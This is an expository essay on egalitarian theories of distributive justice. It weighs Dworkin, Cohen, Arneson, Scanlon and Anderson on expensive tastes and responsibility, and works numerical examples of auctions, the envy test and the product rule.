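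Cohen replies that it takes hardly any. Anyone who refuses Louis must, trivially, think he is asking for more than his fair share, but shares could be fair when they give people equal opportunity for welfare. In the example of the ten people, £100 gave Louis the same opportunity as everybody else, and he used it to acquire a taste that left him less satisfied. Someone born with a *c* of 2 who cannot change it never had that opportunity with £100, and would get £182.

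Cohen is right that Dworkin's argument shows only that fair shares cannot depend on how satisfied people actually are, because then Louis could enlarge his share by changing his tastes. It doesn't follow that fair shares have nothing to do with welfare. Nicholas (1995), in *The Role of Welfare in an Egalitarian Metric*, similarly finds that many of Dworkin's arguments presuppose the resource view they are meant to support, and that the rest rely on how odd it seems to compensate anyone for expensive tastes.

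Dworkin later answered that equal opportunity for welfare collapses into equality of welfare, as Knight recounts in *Welfare Luck Egalitarianism and Expensive Tastes* (2015). Dworkin reasoned that people cultivate a taste because of some further taste that they did not cultivate, so in the end nobody chooses their tastes. Louis might say that he never chose to admire refinement. If that excuses him, equal opportunity for welfare requires paying for his claret. Whether it excuses him depends on what people are responsible for.

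### Reasonable regret

Dworkin's other argument concerns overall success, his term for a person's own judgment of how valuable his or her life is. He had already argued that Jill's stern standards are no reason to move money to her from the easily contented Jack. He then tries to correct for such standards by asking each of them to compare their present life with the best life they could have under ideal conditions. Jack believes that with enough resources he could solve the riddle of the universe's origin, so he thinks his present life is only a small fraction as good as it could be. Jill has no comparable dream and thinks her life is not much worse than its best. This test would move money from Jill to Jack, which is no more sensible. Dworkin concludes that the answers to all these questions reflect differences in what the two believe and imagine, not in their lives.

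He then argues in four steps.

1. A low opinion of one's life matters to equality only if it expresses reasonable regret, which is regret at missing what one should have had. Nobody can reasonably regret not living as long as Methuselah, but people can reasonably regret lacking the physical and mental powers that most others have.
2. Nobody can reasonably regret lacking an unfairly large share of resources, although anyone can reasonably regret lacking a fair one.
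3. So the planner has to know which shares are fair before she can measure anyone's regret.
4. If she then moves resources to make people's regrets equal, she gives some of them less than the share she has just assumed to be fair.

One response is to let the theory itself define a fair share. Jack could then reasonably regret lacking extra resources only if he would have as much left to regret as other people once he had them. Dworkin objects that this leads to an infinite regress. To decide whether Jack should have a million dollars more, the planner must know how much he would reasonably regret at that level, which she can measure only against a further level, say two million more, and so on. She could stop the regress by declaring some division fair and measuring from there, but then any division would satisfy the theory, since nobody who has a fair share can reasonably regret not having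 a larger one.

Another response is to use equal shares only as a baseline for measuring regret. The planner measures each person's regret against the life they could have had with an equal share, then divides resources unequally to make the regrets equal. Dworkin replies that Jack can still complain, because the planner took money from him using a calculation that assumed he was entitled to an equal share.

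Cohen does not dispute the steps, but says that the independent theory of fair shares could again be equal opportunity for welfare. This reply works less well here than it did for Louis. If welfare means overall success, the planner cannot measure anyone's opportunity for it without measuring reasonable regret, and to do that she must already know the fair shares. Cohen's reply therefore works only if welfare means something she can measure without a theory of fairness, such as enjoyment or satisfied preferences. He uses those two meanings and sets overall success aside as very hard to handle.

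The argument thus rules out equalizing people's verdicts on their lives, but not equalizing how far they get what they want.

Dworkin also objects to equalizing enjoyment because people value it differently. He describes two scholars who care about creative work, one of whom would give up more social pleasure for it. A planner who equalized enjoyment might send money to the more dedicated scholar, although he may already have the life he prefers. Dworkin makes a parallel argument about equal success in getting what one wants. Both arguments are good reasons to doubt that either kind of equality matters most, but they don't show that equal resources would be better.

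### The person who absorbs almost everything

In the last row of the table, one person with a *c* of 10,000 takes 99 per cent of the money, and everybody else's satisfaction falls from 100 to less than 1. Arrow raised this problem against maximin. He wrote that there could easily be medical procedures that keep people barely alive and give them little satisfaction, but cost so much that they reduce everyone else to poverty. Maximin seems to require them, as it requires the costly treatment in Harsanyi's example. Arrow also imagined someone who cannot get much pleasure from anything. That person may well be the worst off, and the whole distribution would then be designed around him even though extra income does him little good.

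This problem is more serious than Louis's case. Arrow's patients did not choose to be ill, so a planner cannot solve the problem by refusing to pay for choices.

The example also shows that the worst-off-first rule is oddly sensitive to whether money can help the hundredth person at all. If it can't, the rule gives no reason to spend anything on him. If £10,000 buys him a single unit of satisfaction, as in the table, the rule gives him £9,902. Strict equality of welfare is worse when money can't help him, because the only way to make other people equal to him is to bring them down to his level.

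Rawls replied that such cases will not arise in practice, because in a well-run society the prospects of the worst off rise along with those of the better off. Arrow thought this was plainly false, since a government can help the rich and hurt the poor by cutting both welfare payments and taxes on high incomes. He added that if everyone's prospects did rise together, maximin and the sum rule would lead to the same policies. Rawls can avoid the problem of the joyless person more directly by comparing incomes instead of satisfactions, since a joyless person with an ordinary income then isn't the worst off. But comparing incomes also ignores the haemophiliac's medical costs.

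Arrow also showed that Harsanyi's chooser behind the veil of ignorance would favour maximin if his aversion to risk were unlimited. With the numbers in the last row, he would turn down a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of a satisfaction of 100 and a 1 per cent chance of 0.01 to be certain of 0.99, and very few people are that cautious.

Lowering inequality aversion (ρ) from the extreme reduces this person's share only gradually. At ρ = 2, the planner still gives him £5,025, which buys him half a unit of satisfaction. At ρ = 1, the product rule, he gets £100 like everyone else. Under the share formula, a person with a high enough *c* gets most of the budget whenever ρ is above 1.

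### Adding efficiency to equality

Defenders of equal welfare can answer that equality is not the only thing that matters. Cohen distinguishes objections to equal welfare that appeal to equality from those that appeal to other values. If a man shops at Fortnum's, an expensive London grocer, because he can't be bothered to walk to a street market, making others pay for his waste is itself unequal treatment. If treating kidney patients would lower everyone else's welfare too far, that may be a good reason to do less for them, but the reason isn't equality. Someone can therefore hold that welfare is the right thing to equalize and also that a planner should stop equalizing it when doing so would sacrifice too much of other values.

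Volacu and Dervis (2016), in *Pluralist welfare egalitarianism and the expensive tastes objection*, also use this kind of pluralism to answer the objection about Louis. They doubt that Cohen's appeal to responsibility can answer it, at least within theories that let principles of justice depend on facts about the world. They first try adding a utilitarian constraint to equality of welfare, and then a weak Pareto constraint. They argue that both theories consistently separate the expensive tastes that deserve compensation from those that do not, but they reject both because of their other, unattractive implications.

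In its simplest form, a utilitarian constraint would allow a transfer towards equality only if it did not reduce total satisfaction. This rules out payments to Louis and to the person with a *c* of 10,000, because they gain less satisfaction from a pound than anyone else does. It allows full compensation for the kidney patient whose dialysis costs £20. In that example, satisfaction levels off as money increases, so after an equal split the patient, who has less left after paying for dialysis, gains more from the next pound than a healthy person does. But the constraint also blocks any extra help for the disabled person in Sen's example, who gets half as much satisfaction from every pound. It distinguishes the cases by how much satisfaction the next pound would add, regardless of whether a person's costs come from an illness or a cultivated taste.

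A weak Pareto constraint rules out an option if another option would make everyone better off. The constraint handles Louis better, provided that he responds to incentives. If the planner promises to pay for new tastes, he cultivates his and everyone ends up at 90.9. If she refuses and he gives up the idea, all ten stay at 100, so the constraint rules out the promise. But she cannot deter someone who was born with a *c* of 2. Refusing to help him would leave him at 50 instead of 90.9, so the constraint permits the payment.

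If Louis would cultivate the taste even at his own expense, refusing to pay him also leaves him at 50, so the constraint no longer applies and equality requires the planner to pay him. His stubbornness gives him a claim to other people's money. The constraint also doesn't limit how much goes to the person who absorbs almost everything, because he is always worse off if the others keep their money.

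Volacu and Dervis defend a third version, in which fairness limits the pursuit of equal welfare. They think this limit is morally plausible and doesn't raise decisive new objections. But defenders of any theory of this type have to answer Dworkin's question about Louis. If they define "fair" as an equal share of resources, they concede Dworkin's main point; otherwise, they have to explain what they mean by it.

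Mack (2023), in *Two Demands upon Luck Egalitarians*, argues more generally that egalitarians who count inequality as one bad thing among several must explain how the different values combine. Choosing a value of ρ is one exact way to do this, since it fixes how much total satisfaction the planner will give up for a more equal division. But if Louis and the haemophiliac have the same *c*, they get the same share at every value of ρ. To treat them differently, the planner needs information beyond how satisfied each person is, such as how each of them came to need so much.

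## Whether people are responsible for what they want

Louis may differ from the haemophiliac in having chosen his costly desire. Rawls went further and held that citizens in general can take charge of their ends, which looked hard to reconcile with his refusal to reward effort. Cohen adds that even if we can't tell how much of people's effort is to their credit, it doesn't follow that effort should go unrewarded.

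The same reasoning suggests that people who are partly responsible for their tastes should bear part of the cost. Suppose again that ten people share £1,000, and that nine have a *c* of 1 and the tenth has a *c* of 2. He gets £100 if the planner ignores his taste and £182 if she compensates him fully. If he is partly responsible for his taste, his share should be between the two, but the planner can't say where without knowing what being responsible for a taste involves.

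### Three senses of responsibility

In *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, Arneson (1989) distinguishes three things people might mean when they say someone is responsible for his tastes. They might mean that his tastes came about entirely through factors he controlled, which Arneson thinks is never true, because biology and society influence everybody's tastes. They might mean that he could change his tastes now, with some effort or sacrifice, however he came by them. Or they might mean that he accepts his tastes as his own.

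If the tenth person could change his tastes now, the planner may have a cheaper option than compensating him for them. Cohen's rule is that someone who couldn't have avoided a disadvantage but could overcome it can ask for help doing so, unless the help would cost more than compensation. Suppose a £30 course would bring the tenth person's *c* down to 1. If the planner pays for the course and splits the remaining £970 equally, everyone reaches a satisfaction of 97, compared with 90.9 under full compensation. The course is worth buying at any price below about £91.

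This works well for a dislike of tap water but less well for a love of music, because the music lover may not want to be cured. Much of the debate is about whether his attachment to the taste strengthens or weakens his claim.

### Where Arneson, Cohen and Dworkin draw the line

Arneson thinks justice requires equal opportunity for welfare. He defines welfare as the satisfaction of the self-interested preferences a person would still have after calm, well-informed reflection. At the start of adult life, each person faces a tree of possible choices, and each path through it has an expected level of satisfaction. Roughly, opportunities are equal if everyone could expect the same satisfaction by choosing prudently. Later inequalities are not unjust if they result from people's own choices or negligence.

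For example, suppose two 18-year-olds can each choose a safe career with a satisfaction of 60 or a risky one with an even chance of 100 or 30. If one takes the risk and ends up at 30, he has no claim on the other. If a third was born with costly desires that halve these figures, her highest expected satisfaction is 32.5 instead of 65, so she does have a claim. Arneson also adjusts for differences in people's ability to choose well. Guardrails at cliff edges and compulsory pension saving help people who are bad at foreseeing danger or resisting temptation.

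Cohen thinks this principle is nearly right but too narrow. Tiny Tim, the disabled boy in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, has such a sunny temperament that his opportunities for happiness are better than most people's. Egalitarians would still give him a wheelchair, without asking how happy he was. Cohen therefore wants to equalize access to "advantage", which includes satisfaction and resources such as working legs. He would compensate people for any disadvantage that doesn't reflect their own choice. He admits that he can't say systematically what counts as an advantage or how to compare one person's mix of advantages with another's. A planner would have to settle both questions before applying his view.

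Dworkin holds people responsible for their tastes and ambitions, which he counts as part of the person, but not for their physical and mental powers, which he counts as part of their circumstances. People must therefore bear the cost of their tastes and ambitions, but they can claim compensation for poor physical or mental powers. He makes an exception for cravings, because the person would rather be without them. In *The Resources of Liberal Equality*, the political philosopher Clayton (2000) reports Dworkin's example of someone who finds tap water unbearable, sees no good reason for this, and wishes he could drink it.

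| Would they compensate? | Arneson | Cohen (1989) | Dworkin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louis, who trained himself to need claret | No | No | No |
| Paul, who loves photography and can't help hating fishing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone unusually sensitive to cold | Yes | Yes | No, on Cohen's reading |
| The man whose arms hurt after he moves them | Yes | Yes | No, on Cohen's reading |
| Tiny Tim, who is happy but needs a wheelchair | No | Yes | Yes |
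| The man who can't bear tap water | Yes, if he can't help it | Yes, if he can't help it | Yes |

Paul can afford to go fishing as easily as Fred can, so Dworkin sees no inequality between them. Cohen objects that fishing is no use to Paul, who hates it and can't help hating it. He would subsidize Paul's photography, much as towns subsidize leisure facilities. He also accuses Dworkin of inconsistency. Dworkin thinks it unfair if one man can earn a living at work he enjoys and another can't, merely because the public wants what the first man likes making. But if fishing tackle is cheap and cameras are expensive because many people fish and few take pictures, the same kind of luck decides who has a satisfying hobby. It is hard to see why that luck should matter for work but not for hobbies.

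Discussing people who feel the cold, Cohen argues that discomfort matters in itself. Part of the reason for helping poor people with winter electricity bills is that being cold is unpleasant, whether or not it stops them doing anything.

The man with painful arms is a clearer example of the same point, because he can move his arms better than most people can. Cohen distinguishes what is difficult from what is costly. Writing a cheque for £500 is easy but costly, while carrying a friend to the airport on the back of a bicycle is very difficult but may not be at all costly for a keen cyclist. For this man, moving his arms is easy but costly. A defender of Dworkin could say that the man lacks the power to move them without pain. Cohen replies that anyone who says this is already compensating for suffering and only calling it a lack of resources.

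### Regretting the price but not the taste

Dworkin would compensate people for their cravings because they disown them. Cohen suspects that disowning a taste matters only as evidence that the person didn't choose it. If a wise teacher had warned someone that a taste in music would bring him nothing but frustration, and he had cultivated it anyway, he would get less sympathy for later wishing to be rid of it. If the planner can offer a free and painless cure, anyone willing to take it should get it, whether he gives up the taste with relief or with some regret.

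Most people with expensive tastes regret only the price and don't disown the tastes themselves. Ticket prices aren't part of what makes Alban Berg's music good, so someone who loves it can campaign for a subsidized concert hall without betraying his own values.

In 2004 Cohen clarified that his position depends on whether people are responsible for a taste's expense, not for the taste itself. Knight illustrates the difference with the example of Steve, who deliberately acquired a taste for steak when it cost £2, the same as a hamburger, and could not have foreseen that the price would rise to £10. He chose the taste but not its expense. Dworkin calls this bad price luck, as opposed to the bad preference luck of having an expensive taste. If Steve had known that the price was likely to rise and had gambled that it wouldn't, Cohen would give him nothing.

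Arneson describes a similar case in which two poor tribes receive the same government subsidy. One uses peyote in its religious ceremonies, and the other uses an alcoholic drink made from a different cactus. If the price of peyote rises sharply, the first tribe can ask for a larger subsidy without being any less committed to its religion. The request seems reasonable, which counts against the idea that people who identify with a desire must also accept its cost.

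Dworkin replies that other people's preferences are part of the background against which we judge what is fair, not a resource that some people have and others lack. In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) explains the reasoning. What one person can fairly claim depends partly on the burden it puts on others, and market prices measure that burden because they reflect how much other people want the same things. This is a good reason to limit what Paul or the peyote tribe can get. But a wheelchair also uses labour and materials that other people want, and nobody thinks its price cancels the claim of a person who can't walk.

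### Scanlon's two objections

Scanlon thinks the emphasis on choice is misplaced. In Cohen's account of Scanlon's argument, the fact that people sometimes choose to develop an interest shows that it is the kind of interest a person might never have had. That makes it peripheral, and a peripheral interest creates no urgent claim on other people, even if this person acquired it unwillingly. In Scanlon's example, a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god has a weaker claim to help with the monument than to help with food.

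On Scanlon's view, Louis and Paul are in the same position, while people in pain have an urgent claim because everybody has an interest in avoiding pain. A planner who followed this view would need a list of urgent interests but would not need to know anybody's history.

Cohen has two replies. First, he imagines two people with the same expensive interest, which neither can now lose. One took it up deliberately, knowing its cost, while the other drifted into it or acquired it before an unforeseeable rise in its price. Cohen thinks the second has a stronger claim in justice, though charity might lead us to help both. Second, some people have no interest in religion, yet most of us think that religious freedom is urgent. Scanlon suggests that religion or something like it is central to everyone's life. Cohen asks how the other thing must resemble religion. If it only has to matter a great deal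 to the person, photography may qualify.

Cohen's first reply shows that history makes some difference, but not that it makes as much difference as he thinks. Someone could favour the second person over the first and still give both much lower priority than a hungry person.

Scanlon's other objection concerns a believer whose religion fills him with guilt. He is less satisfied than other people, and he may not have chosen his religion any more than he chose his first language. Cohen's principle therefore seems to entitle him to compensation, which Scanlon finds distinctly odd. Cohen is tempted to reply that people who reject the religion might give him priority for scarce recreational facilities, but he amends his principle instead. Under the amended principle, a planner should compensate for a disadvantage only if it doesn't reflect the person's choice and the person would choose not to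 suffer from it. The believer has no claim because he thinks he ought to feel guilty and so wouldn't choose to be free of the guilt.

The amendment applies only to burdens that are part of the commitment itself. A lame or poor believer who has to make a pilgrimage would be delighted if the journey were easier or cheaper, so he keeps his claim to compensation. He would lose it if his religion required something precisely because it was expensive. Paul and the Berg lover also keep their claims. Cohen thinks the change has a negligible practical effect, but it makes part of his theory depend on what people themselves regard as a disadvantage, while Dworkin's defenders make their whole view depend on that.

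### The continuity test

Dworkin's *Sovereign Virtue* (2000) contains two replies to Cohen. The first is the regress argument already mentioned, that equal opportunity for welfare becomes equality of welfare because nobody chooses their deepest tastes. Arneson had accepted a limited version of this argument, in which the two principles are equivalent if hard determinism is true, meaning that earlier causes fix everything people do and therefore nobody is responsible for anything.

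Short of that, the regress argument excuses too many people. Dworkin expects gamblers to bear their losses although they didn't choose their attitude to risk. If Louis is excused because he didn't choose to admire refinement, the gambler should be excused too. Defenders of a choice-based view can say that both men are responsible for how they acted on motives they didn't choose. Cohen adds that choice is a matter of degree. The more someone knew about the consequences when he chose, the less he has to complain about afterwards.

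In his second reply, Dworkin says that whether a person should bear the cost of his taste doesn't depend on whether he brought it about. It would be bizarre, he says, for someone to ask for compensation because he had the bad luck to find Mozart more intriguing than hip-hop. In his view, people treat their convictions as their own, wherever these came from, and should pay for the tastes that follow from them.

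Clayton develops this into what he calls the first-person test, more often known as the continuity test. A person can claim compensation from someone else only if he regards himself as worse off than that person, all things considered. Clayton imagines David and Michael, who both love football and have the same resources. Michael then acquires a taste for cricket, which costs more, and his level of satisfaction falls. But he is delighted with the change and thinks his life is now more successful than David's. A planner looking only at satisfaction would take money from David to compensate Michael for what Michael considers good luck.

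This test deals easily with pain and cold, unlike the line that Cohen criticized. The man with painful arms would gladly exchange them for Fred's, and the person who shivers in a mild winter would gladly feel the cold less. Clayton argues that Cohen's case is a problem for Dworkin only if resources are just capacities to do things. Under this test, people can also complain about low satisfaction if satisfaction, from whatever source, is what they value. The test changes two entries in Dworkin's column of the table to "yes" and leaves Paul's case as the main disagreement.

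Clayton thinks Paul values the enjoyment of photography, not enjoyment from any source, so he wouldn't want Fred's taste for fishing and can't claim in good faith to be worse off. But Paul can prefer loving photography to loving fishing and still think that Fred, who spends every weekend doing what he loves, has a better life than a photographer who can't afford a camera. Michael, by contrast, thinks his own life has improved. If Paul sincerely thinks his life is going worse than Fred's, he passes the test and should get compensation under Dworkin's approach.

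Making everything depend on people's own view of their position also has a result that few people would accept. Anderson observes that most people who identify as members of the Deaf community don't regard deafness as a grievous defect. She is criticizing a related proposal by the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, but the point applies here too. A deaf woman who wouldn't want to be anyone else can't say that she is worse off all things considered, so the test gives her no claim to a sign language interpreter.

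The test does have political appeal, because people disagree about what makes a life good and it lets them make claims based on their own values without having to accept a planner's list of goods. It also prevents someone from asking his neighbours to compensate him for something he privately considers a blessing. These are good reasons to use the test to filter some claims, but not to make it the only ground for compensation.

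### Tastes based on judgment

Dworkin thinks people should pay for their own expensive tastes because they identify with them. In 2004 Cohen argued that this identification is instead a reason to help them. He distinguished brute tastes, such as his own liking for Diet Coke, from tastes based on a judgment that something is valuable. He had previously opposed compensation for any expensive taste that a person chose to develop, but he now thought that someone who acquires a taste because he judges it worth having can't reasonably be expected to have acted otherwise. Making such people go without, he wrote, means asking them "to accept an alienation from what is deep in them".

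Louis poses an obvious difficulty for Cohen's revised view. He acquired his taste because he thought it would make his life better, which looks like a judgment of value, so the view seems to require other people to pay for his claret. Dworkin had said long before that Louis's claim was, if anything, less appealing than that of someone who tries an expensive experience on a whim and gets hooked, because Louis acted so deliberately in his own interests. Cohen hinted that he would still refuse compensation to snobs and to people who had gambled on being able to afford their tastes. Knight finds this puzzling, since they too act on judgments of value.

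Knight also argues that hardly any tastes are both chosen and brute. He imagines a man called Jerry who acquires a taste for Diet Coke. If Jerry set out to acquire it, he judged it worth acquiring. If he only wanted to know what it was like, he judged that finding out was worthwhile. If he picks his drinks by rolling dice, he judges that leaving things to chance is a good way to live. In each case he could have avoided the taste only by going against some judgment of his own. The only exceptions are people who act on pure impulse, and it would be strange to hold them more responsible than people who stop to think. Cohen's new position is therefore very close to equality of welfare.

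The argument depends on treating Jerry's curiosity about a drink like a lifelong devotion to opera. Knight recognizes this and suggests that judgments of value may reduce a person's responsibility by different amounts, depending on how hard it would have been to act against them. Compensation would then still depend on responsibility, as Cohen originally proposed, and the opera lover might get more help than Jerry. That seems more sensible than either of Cohen's positions, though it requires the planner to make finer judgments about responsibility.

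### Anderson's complaint

Anderson calls the whole family of views luck egalitarianism. *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000), a reply to her, describes the luck egalitarian ideal as a society in which people's life prospects differ only because of voluntary choices or faulty conduct for which they are responsible. Luck egalitarians object to inequalities caused by brute luck, which is luck that doesn't come from a risk the person chose to take and could have avoided. Anderson thinks this ideal is too harsh to people who make bad choices and insulting to people who have bad luck.

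Her first example of harshness is an uninsured driver who causes a crash by making an illegal turn. On the strictest version of the view, which she finds in the work of the legal philosopher Eric Rakowski, he has no claim in justice to medical care. If he survives but loses his sight, a post office could turn away his guide dog while admitting the dogs of people born blind. People who give up paid work to look after children or sick relatives also do badly, because the theory holds them responsible for poverty that results from a way of life they chose.

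She brings out the insult by imagining letters that a State Equality Board sends with the compensation cheques. The untalented learn that other people don't value what little they have to offer, and the ugly learn that nobody wants to be their friend. Even if the board never sent the letters, people would have to display their inferiority to get help, and officials would have to judge it.

The political theorist Amy Gutmann suggested two replies. The first is that some outcomes are so bad that nobody deserves them, not even the negligent driver. The second is that a law protecting people from their own carelessness, such as a seat belt law, is no great insult. Anderson accepts the spirit of both, but thinks the first leads away from luck egalitarianism. A negligent driver may suffer far more from the death of her son in the crash than from an untreated leg, yet on Anderson's view society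 owes her treatment for the leg and nothing for her grief. The obligation depends on the kind of good at stake, not on how much she has lost or whose fault it was. This view is close to Scanlon's. Louis and Paul would both get medical care, but neither would get help with his pastime.

Cohen has a different defence. He never claimed that equality is the only value, so he can accept that a humane society may treat the driver for other reasons. He also anticipated the complaint about intrusion, and imagined an official from a Ministry of Equality who calls to ask whether you are unusually happy today. He thinks such visits would be a good reason not to pursue equal welfare very far in practice, but don't show that it is the wrong ideal. Other defenders add that Anderson takes the harshest version of the view as typical, and that luck egalitarians can care about stigma as much as anyone else.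 For example, a town can subsidize a darkroom without writing to Paul about his inability to enjoy fishing.

The charge of harshness is much stronger for injuries than for expensive tastes, because Louis still has the same £100 as everyone else if the planner refuses him. The charge of intrusion is stronger for tastes, because a doctor can see a broken leg, but nobody can see whether Paul could have learned to like fishing.

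### What a planner would have to find out

A preference-satisfaction objective uses none of this information, and what people ask for doesn't reveal it. Louis, Paul and someone with a craving may all request the same expensive thing every week. To tell them apart, a planner who followed Cohen's original view would have to know how each acquired the desire, what he knew about its cost at the time, and whether he could get rid of it now. To follow Arneson's view, she would also have to know how good each is at making prudent choices. To apply the continuity test, she would have to know how each compares his life with other people's, and whether he is telling the truth about it.

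Arneson concedes that real agencies would be "staggeringly ignorant" of such facts. Some of the information is impossible to collect, and people don't trust governments with much of the rest. He thinks that agencies could still judge roughly who faces very grim prospects, and that equal shares of resources may often be the best available stand-in for equal opportunity.

Even a fairly accurate test would wrongly refuse many people. Suppose 100 people have expensive tastes, 20 of them chose their tastes knowing the cost, and an investigator judges each case correctly 80 per cent of the time. She rightly refuses 16 of the 20 who chose and wrongly refuses 16 of the 80 who didn't, so half of her refusals are mistakes. If only five of the 100 had chosen, she would refuse four of them and 19 of the others, and more than four in five refusals would be mistakes. The number who chose may well be small.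 Kaplow notes that writers on expensive tastes rarely ask why anybody would want to acquire one, since an expensive taste by definition makes a person harder to satisfy.

The two kinds of mistake also differ in who bears the loss. Suppose 100 people share £10,000 and one of them has a *c* of 2. If he didn't choose his taste, wrongly refusing him extra money leaves him with a satisfaction of 50 instead of 99. If he did choose it, wrongly giving him extra money lowers everyone else's satisfaction by about one unit. Anyone who thinks large losses to one person matter more than small losses to many should therefore prefer a lenient test, at least while costly tastes are rare and only moderately expensive.

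But leniency would change how people behave. Kaplow points out that people insured against accidentally acquiring an expensive taste have less reason to be careful. They would also have a reason to describe their choices as bad luck, an objection that *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017), a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, attributes to Anderson. One student in the notes wonders whether Anderson's own theory would similarly encourage people to complain of oppression.

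The planner might also overlook how people came to want what they want. In an example from Boston Review, a parent is dividing an estate between children with very different ambitions. Bob wants to climb Everest and will need a large team of sherpas, and Karl needs an eighteenth-century violin. On this account, equal shares would be fair if the children had equal opportunities while growing up and formed their plans as a result. A planner who meets Bob and Karl as adults can't tell from their plans whether that happened.

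One way to avoid investigating individuals is to judge kinds of desire instead. Arneson observes that the law already does something similar. It accommodates people's aversion to public nudity, which is widespread and very hard to change, but not an aversion to badly dressed strangers, which is rarer and easier to get over. A rule of this kind could adjust for a person's first language, which almost nobody chooses, or pay a heating allowance to everyone with a medical condition that makes them sensitive to cold. It would also treat Louis and Paul the same, because it would classify both as men with expensive hobbies.

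## Equal shares: auctions, insurance and the product rule

A planner who gives everybody an equal share doesn't have to find out how Louis and Paul came by their tastes, but she does have to decide what an equal share is when people want different things. Giving everyone the same amount of every good would leave someone who drinks only beer with claret he has no use for. In the second part of *What Is Equality?*, Dworkin proposes giving people equal purchasing power and letting them bid for goods.

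### The island auction

Dworkin imagines castaways dividing up a desert island by auction, each starting with the same number of clamshells to use as money. In *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, Williams and Otsuka describe the auction as continuing, with smaller lots where necessary, until everything sells and nobody wants to run it again. The result should pass the envy test, meaning that nobody prefers someone else's bundle of resources to their own. "Envy" here is a preference, not an emotion. The idea comes from the economists Duncan Foley and Hal Varian, as the *Editors' Note* to an essay by Varian points out.

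Pomona College's *Dworkin's Auction* (2023), a set of lecture notes, explains how this differs from equal welfare. What a person gets depends on his own tastes, because he chooses what to bid for, and on other people's, because he has to outbid them. The price he pays for something reflects what others give up when he gets it. A tiny apartment in Manhattan can therefore be as large a share as a ranch in Wyoming.

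Suppose three people have 100 tokens each, and the island holds 10 bottles of claret and 30 of beer.

| What they want | Price of claret | Price of beer | Each claret drinker gets | Each beer drinker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two want only claret, one wants only beer | 20 tokens | 3.3 tokens | 5 bottles | 30 bottles |
| One wants only claret, two want only beer | 10 tokens | 6.7 tokens | 10 bottles | 15 bottles |

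Nobody in either row would swap. But a claret drinker's tokens buy twice as much in the second row as in the first, although his taste is the same in both, because that taste is costly only when someone else shares it. This assumes a fixed stock. If people have to manufacture the goods, a rare taste may be the expensive one, as Paul's photography was.

### What the envy test leaves open

Now suppose that Ann drinks only claret, Ben drinks only beer, and Carol likes both and thinks a bottle of claret is as good as three beers. The market clears when claret costs 15 tokens and beer costs 5. Ann buys 6⅔ bottles of claret and Ben buys 20 beers. Carol spends half her tokens on each drink and gets 3⅓ bottles of claret and 10 beers.

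A planner could pass the envy test without an auction. If she gave Ann, Ben and Carol a third of everything each, nobody would prefer another's bundle, because the bundles would be identical, though Ann would have no use for her beer. The planner could instead give Ann 7 bottles of claret, Ben 17 beers, and Carol 3 bottles of claret and 13 beers. Nothing would be wasted and nobody would want to swap. But at the auction's prices these bundles are worth 105, 85 and 110 tokens, and Ben has three fewer beers than he could have bought with an equal budget.

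Critics of Dworkin conclude that the envy test has no conceptual connection with the auction. They are right that the test can't show that an auction is needed, or that the auction's result is the only equal one. The natural reply is that the test was never meant to be sufficient for equality. Clayton notes that Dworkin treats it as a necessary condition and thinks justice also excludes certain kinds of arbitrariness that the test allows. Ben complains that Ann and Carol got bundles he couldn't have matched with a third of the island's purchasing power. That seems fair, but it assumes that equal purchasing power is the right standard, which the auction can't prove.

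Arnsperger (1997), in *Reformulating Equality of Resources*, blames some of the confusion on Dworkin's imprecision and argues that both the test and the kind of preferences it uses need restating.

### Why the auction maximizes a product

Economists call the auction's outcome a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. For a standard class of preferences, the division people reach by trading from equal budgets also maximizes the product of their satisfactions. Garg, Tao and Végh (2024), in *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare*, trace this result to Eisenberg and Gale in 1959.

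The example of Ann, Ben and Carol shows why. Ann's satisfaction is the number of bottles of claret she has, Ben's is the number of beers he has, and Carol's is her number of beers plus three for each bottle of claret. After the auction their satisfactions are 6⅔, 20 and 20, and the product is about 2,667, compared with 2,618 for the planner's alternative of 7, 17 and 22. To raise the product, the planner has to move a bottle to someone whose satisfaction it would raise by a larger percentage. But one more bottle of claret would raise either Ann's or Carol's satisfaction by 15 per cent, and one more beer would raise either Ben's or Carol's by 5 per cent, so no small move raises the product.

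Those percentages equal the token prices. If doubling a person's bundle doubles her satisfaction, the percentages for everything in the bundle must add up to 100. Carol's 3⅓ bottles at 15 and 10 beers at 5 add up to 100, and Ann's claret and Ben's beer each come to 100 too. The product rule therefore gives everyone a bundle worth 100 tokens, even though the planner who follows it doesn't use tokens.

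The same reasoning explains why rescaling one person's satisfaction doesn't change which division is best. Suppose Carol gets ten times as much satisfaction as before from every drink. Every possible division then has a product ten times as large, so the same division still has the largest product. *Matching Markets* (2021) explains that multiplying all of a buyer's valuations by the same number doesn't change what she would buy at any given prices, so it can't change the market outcome. Under the sum rule, however, Carol would now get all 40 bottles.

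Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017), in *Competitive division of a mixed manna*, find the result remarkable partly because it shows that a rule about resources can also be stated as a rule about satisfaction. This matters for the dispute between Dworkin and his opponents because he rejects rules based only on how satisfied people are, yet one such rule, the product rule, often produces the division he favors. The two approaches still justify this division differently, and they produce different divisions when the conditions for the result fail.

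### Where the product rule and the auction diverge

The goods must be divisible, and a mixture of two bundles must satisfy a person at least as much as the two bundles do on average. Doubling everything in a person's bundle must double that person's satisfaction. These conditions allow for people like Carol, who will trade one drink for another at a fixed rate, and for people who want goods in fixed proportions, such as left and right shoes. Bogomolnaia and colleagues add that most empirical work uses preferences of this general kind.

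When money brings diminishing returns, the product rule can give people unequal shares. Suppose two people share £100, one whose satisfaction equals his money and another whose satisfaction is the square root of hers. An equal split gives them £50 each, but the product rule gives him about £67 and her about £33, because each extra pound adds less to her satisfaction than the one before. Multiplying her satisfaction by ten at every income would not change this result.

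The kidney patient is a more important exception. If dialysis costs £60 and the patient and a healthy person share £100, an equal split leaves the patient unable to pay for it. Suppose each person's satisfaction equals the money they have left after medical bills, except that the patient's is zero if he goes without dialysis. The product rule then gives him £80 and the healthy person £20, so that both have £20 to live on. The preference-satisfaction objective therefore treats the patient much better than equal purchasing power does.

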